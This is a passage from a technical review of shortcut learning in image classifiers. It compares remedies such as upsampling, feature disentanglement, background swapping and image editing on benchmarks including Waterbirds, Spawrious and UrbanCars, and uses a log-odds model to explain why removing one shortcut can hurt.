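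The table above also applies only when someone has labelled the groups. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels with SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the influential parts of each image and clusters the maps. It worked almost perfectly on Squares. On the smiling portraits, it assigned 30 images to one of the small groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. It produced no usable labels for the blond-hair task, where the clusters often matched background colour instead of gender.

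### When rebalancing is enough

A strong correlation does less damage if there are plenty of counterexamples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* tested upsampling of the rare groups on three tasks in which the two concepts agreed in 95% of training images. The tasks were telling low digits from high ones, where the correlated concept was stroke thickness; detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, where it was the patient's sex; and detecting deposits in retinal scans, where it was an artificial filter applied to some of the images.

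The benchmark also included methods that split a network's features into two parts, one for each concept, and penalise statistical dependence between the parts. The table shows AUROC on test images with the correlation reversed, so that the concepts agreed in only 5% of cases.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Upsampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
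| Separation by distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both together | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On the X-rays, standard training did slightly worse than chance, and upsampling alone achieved almost all of the best methods' improvement over it. Upsampling also raised the AUROC on the ordinary test set from 0.79 to 0.88. Adding separation by distance correlation made a clear difference only on the retinal scans.

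Penalizing distance correlation on its own helped little on the X-rays, probably because the penalty conflicts with the labels. If fluid and sex agree in 95% of the training images, two sets of features that predict them well can't be independent. Upsampling removes that conflict. Separating the features by mutual information worked without upsampling, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for upsampling.

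Upsampling may have done so well here because the minority groups had more images. The benchmark created the correlation by using a subset of the X-ray collection's 100,014 training images. Even if it had kept only a tenth of them, each minority group would have had about 250 images, compared with 8 in Squares.

Upsampling did not remove the correlated concept from the network. Using the features meant for detecting fluid, a classifier could still identify the patient's sex in 67% of cases, compared with 85% after standard training and 54% with the combined method. If someone later retrained the last layer on unbalanced images, the network might use sex as a shortcut.

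### When a group is empty

If every triangle is red and nothing else is red, no choice of weights can help, because a red detector and a triangle detector both classify every available image correctly.

Making the missing combinations gets round this problem by adding information about which concept matters. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this for photographs in three steps:

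1. A small network separates the object from its background.
2. A generative model fills the hole that the object leaves in the background.
3. During training, the program pastes each object onto backgrounds from other images, including images of other classes.

For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking which patches of 287 training images contained the bird. The small network learned from these marks and processed the rest of the images. Roder and Schweighofer then compared the remedies on the full training set and on one without counterexamples. They used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the older remedies scored lower than in some earlier trials.

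| Method | Worst group, all training images | Worst group, majority groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Earlier editing method, with exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

Without counterexamples, all three reweighting methods did worse than standard training. Kirichenko and colleagues had far more success retraining a network of this kind, but their retraining images included counterexamples. Background swapping lost very little accuracy without counterexamples. Its score of 92.2% is close to what a perfect bird classifier would get, because some species are mislabelled.

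The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little. Filling them with the image's average colour instead of using the generative model lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Marking too little of the bird was much more harmful than marking too much, possibly because parts of the bird then remain in the "background" and end up in images of the other class. When the training data had no counterexamples, general-purpose alterations, such as blending two training images, reduced worst-group accuracy to 15.9%.

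The method works only if the two concepts occupy different parts of the image. It would not help with red triangles, because a triangle cut out and pasted elsewhere is still red. A developer would have to recolour the triangles instead, and would need to know that colour was the problem.

### Backgrounds shared by several classes

In the examples so far, each value of the correlated concept points to one class. Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, also includes many-to-many correlations, in which two breeds share the same two backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only in deserts and jungles in the training images, while labradors and corgis appear only on dirt and snow. The background then narrows the answer to two breeds, and the network must use the dog's appearance to choose between them. In the test images, the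 pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

A classifier that used only the background would be right half the time in training and never in the test. A network could do much better in training by using the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between them, but it would still fail in the test.

Reweighting has no imbalance to correct here, because each breed appears equally often on its two backgrounds and all the nonempty groups are the same size. In the one-to-one version, 10% of the pictures of every breed have a background common to all four breeds, which at least partly breaks the correlation. Roder and Schweighofer tested both versions at several levels, which differ in the combinations of breed and background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

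| Method | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.5% | 71.7% | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 45.2% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 39.1% |
| Group DRO | 54.9% | 80.1% | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| Earlier editing method | 70.4% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Background swapping | 72.5% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Group DRO improved on standard training in both one-to-one columns but in neither many-to-many column. The two editing methods helped in all four. CLIP, which was not trained on this task, scored 79.9% on the last version, higher than any of the trained classifiers. But it scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds, so its high score may be due more to the number of dog pictures it had already seen than to a general resistance to shortcuts.

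### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Photographs can also contain several shortcuts at once, and a developer may know about only some of them. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts, but none of the carton images in the validation set has it.

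Adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation image reduced a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points. The rise on cartons is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" across all images rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the drop probably has other causes, such as the watermark covering part of the object.

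More training data reduced the effect but did not remove it. Accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP trained on at least hundreds of millions of web images. Some carton pictures in one of those web collections also have watermarks.

Reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, a common way to make a network rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons when the watermark was added, compared with 40 for the standard network. However, the average probability of "carton" across all classes rose by 4.9 points, less than for the standard network, so only the first measure indicates greater reliance on the watermark.

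### Cars with two shortcuts

To study this under controlled conditions, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars. The classifier must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. The supplement to the published version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), puts the training set at 8,000 images, which gives the following numbers:

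| Background | Object | Share | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 380 |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 380 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 20 |

Very few images conflict with both shortcuts, even though the dataset is fairly large. Splitting the images by class and by the two shortcuts gives eight groups, and the smallest have 10 images each. Giving all eight groups equal weight would make one of those images count as much as 361 images from the largest groups. With a third shortcut of the same strength, only one image in 8,000 would conflict with all three.

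Worst-group accuracy is also less informative here, because the worst group is usually the images in which both cues conflict with the car. Li and colleagues therefore measure the drop in accuracy separately for a conflicting background, a conflicting object, and both. They found that methods designed to reduce shortcut use often reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other. Their method uses edited images for each type of shortcut and is meant to avoid this. It does not need group labels, but someone has to list the shortcuts first.

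### Why removing one shortcut can hurt

The log-odds calculation shows how this can happen. *Peel, Don't Whack* analyses a model in which the target and several shortcuts are independent of one another within each class. With unlimited data, the best linear classifier adds the log-odds from each. Suppose the car's visible shape indicates the right class 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(9) ≈ 2.2. The background and the object are each right 95% of the time, which gives ln(19) ≈ 2.9 for each.

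The table shows the total evidence for the correct class when the shape is clear. A negative number means the classifier gives the wrong answer.

| Image | No shortcut removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both cues conflict | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

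At first, a matching background cancels out a conflicting object, so the shape decides the answer. Once the classifier stops using the background, nothing offsets the object, and the classifier gets those cars wrong even though it relies on the object no more than before. Balancing the groups by background alone would have the same effect in this model.

The paper proves that removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this setting, although it can make a particular group worse. In the table, worst-group accuracy is zero before and after the background is removed, so a developer looking only at that figure would miss the damage. The developer does not always have to remove every shortcut. If the shape were 99% reliable, it would be worth 4.6 and would outweigh the object on its own.

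In simulations of the model, each group's accuracy changed in the predicted direction 99.4% of the time. Networks trained on real photographs with added shortcuts showed the same pattern, though the theory covers only linear classifiers. When only half of the training images were edited, the effect was much weaker, and just 35% of the predicted declines occurred.

This only helps with shortcuts that someone has found. Steinmann and colleagues warn that removing the known ones can lead a model to use others that nobody has identified. This is more likely with small datasets, where a feature can match the labels by chance. When Delzer and Bender clustered their tumour images, one cluster consisted of images with a black bar across them, all of which happened to belong to the same class.

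Editing an image can also accidentally change the target concept, which leaves the image with the wrong label. *Peel, Don't Whack* calculates how many such edits the linear model can tolerate. If the target is 99% reliable and one shortcut with 95% reliability remains, the limit is (0.99 − 0.95) / (2 × 0.99 − 1), or about 4% of the edited images. With no shortcuts left, the limit rises to 50%. In a simulation with otherwise noiseless data and a shortcut still in place, one bad edit among 1,000 images reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the classifier had fitted that image.

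The paper's own remedy proposes edits based on the classifier's mistakes. When it chose from a library of exact edits made for each benchmark, it did better on Waterbirds and UrbanCars than methods that use group labels. When it generated the edits itself, it did better than standard training on five of six benchmarks but worse than with the exact edits.
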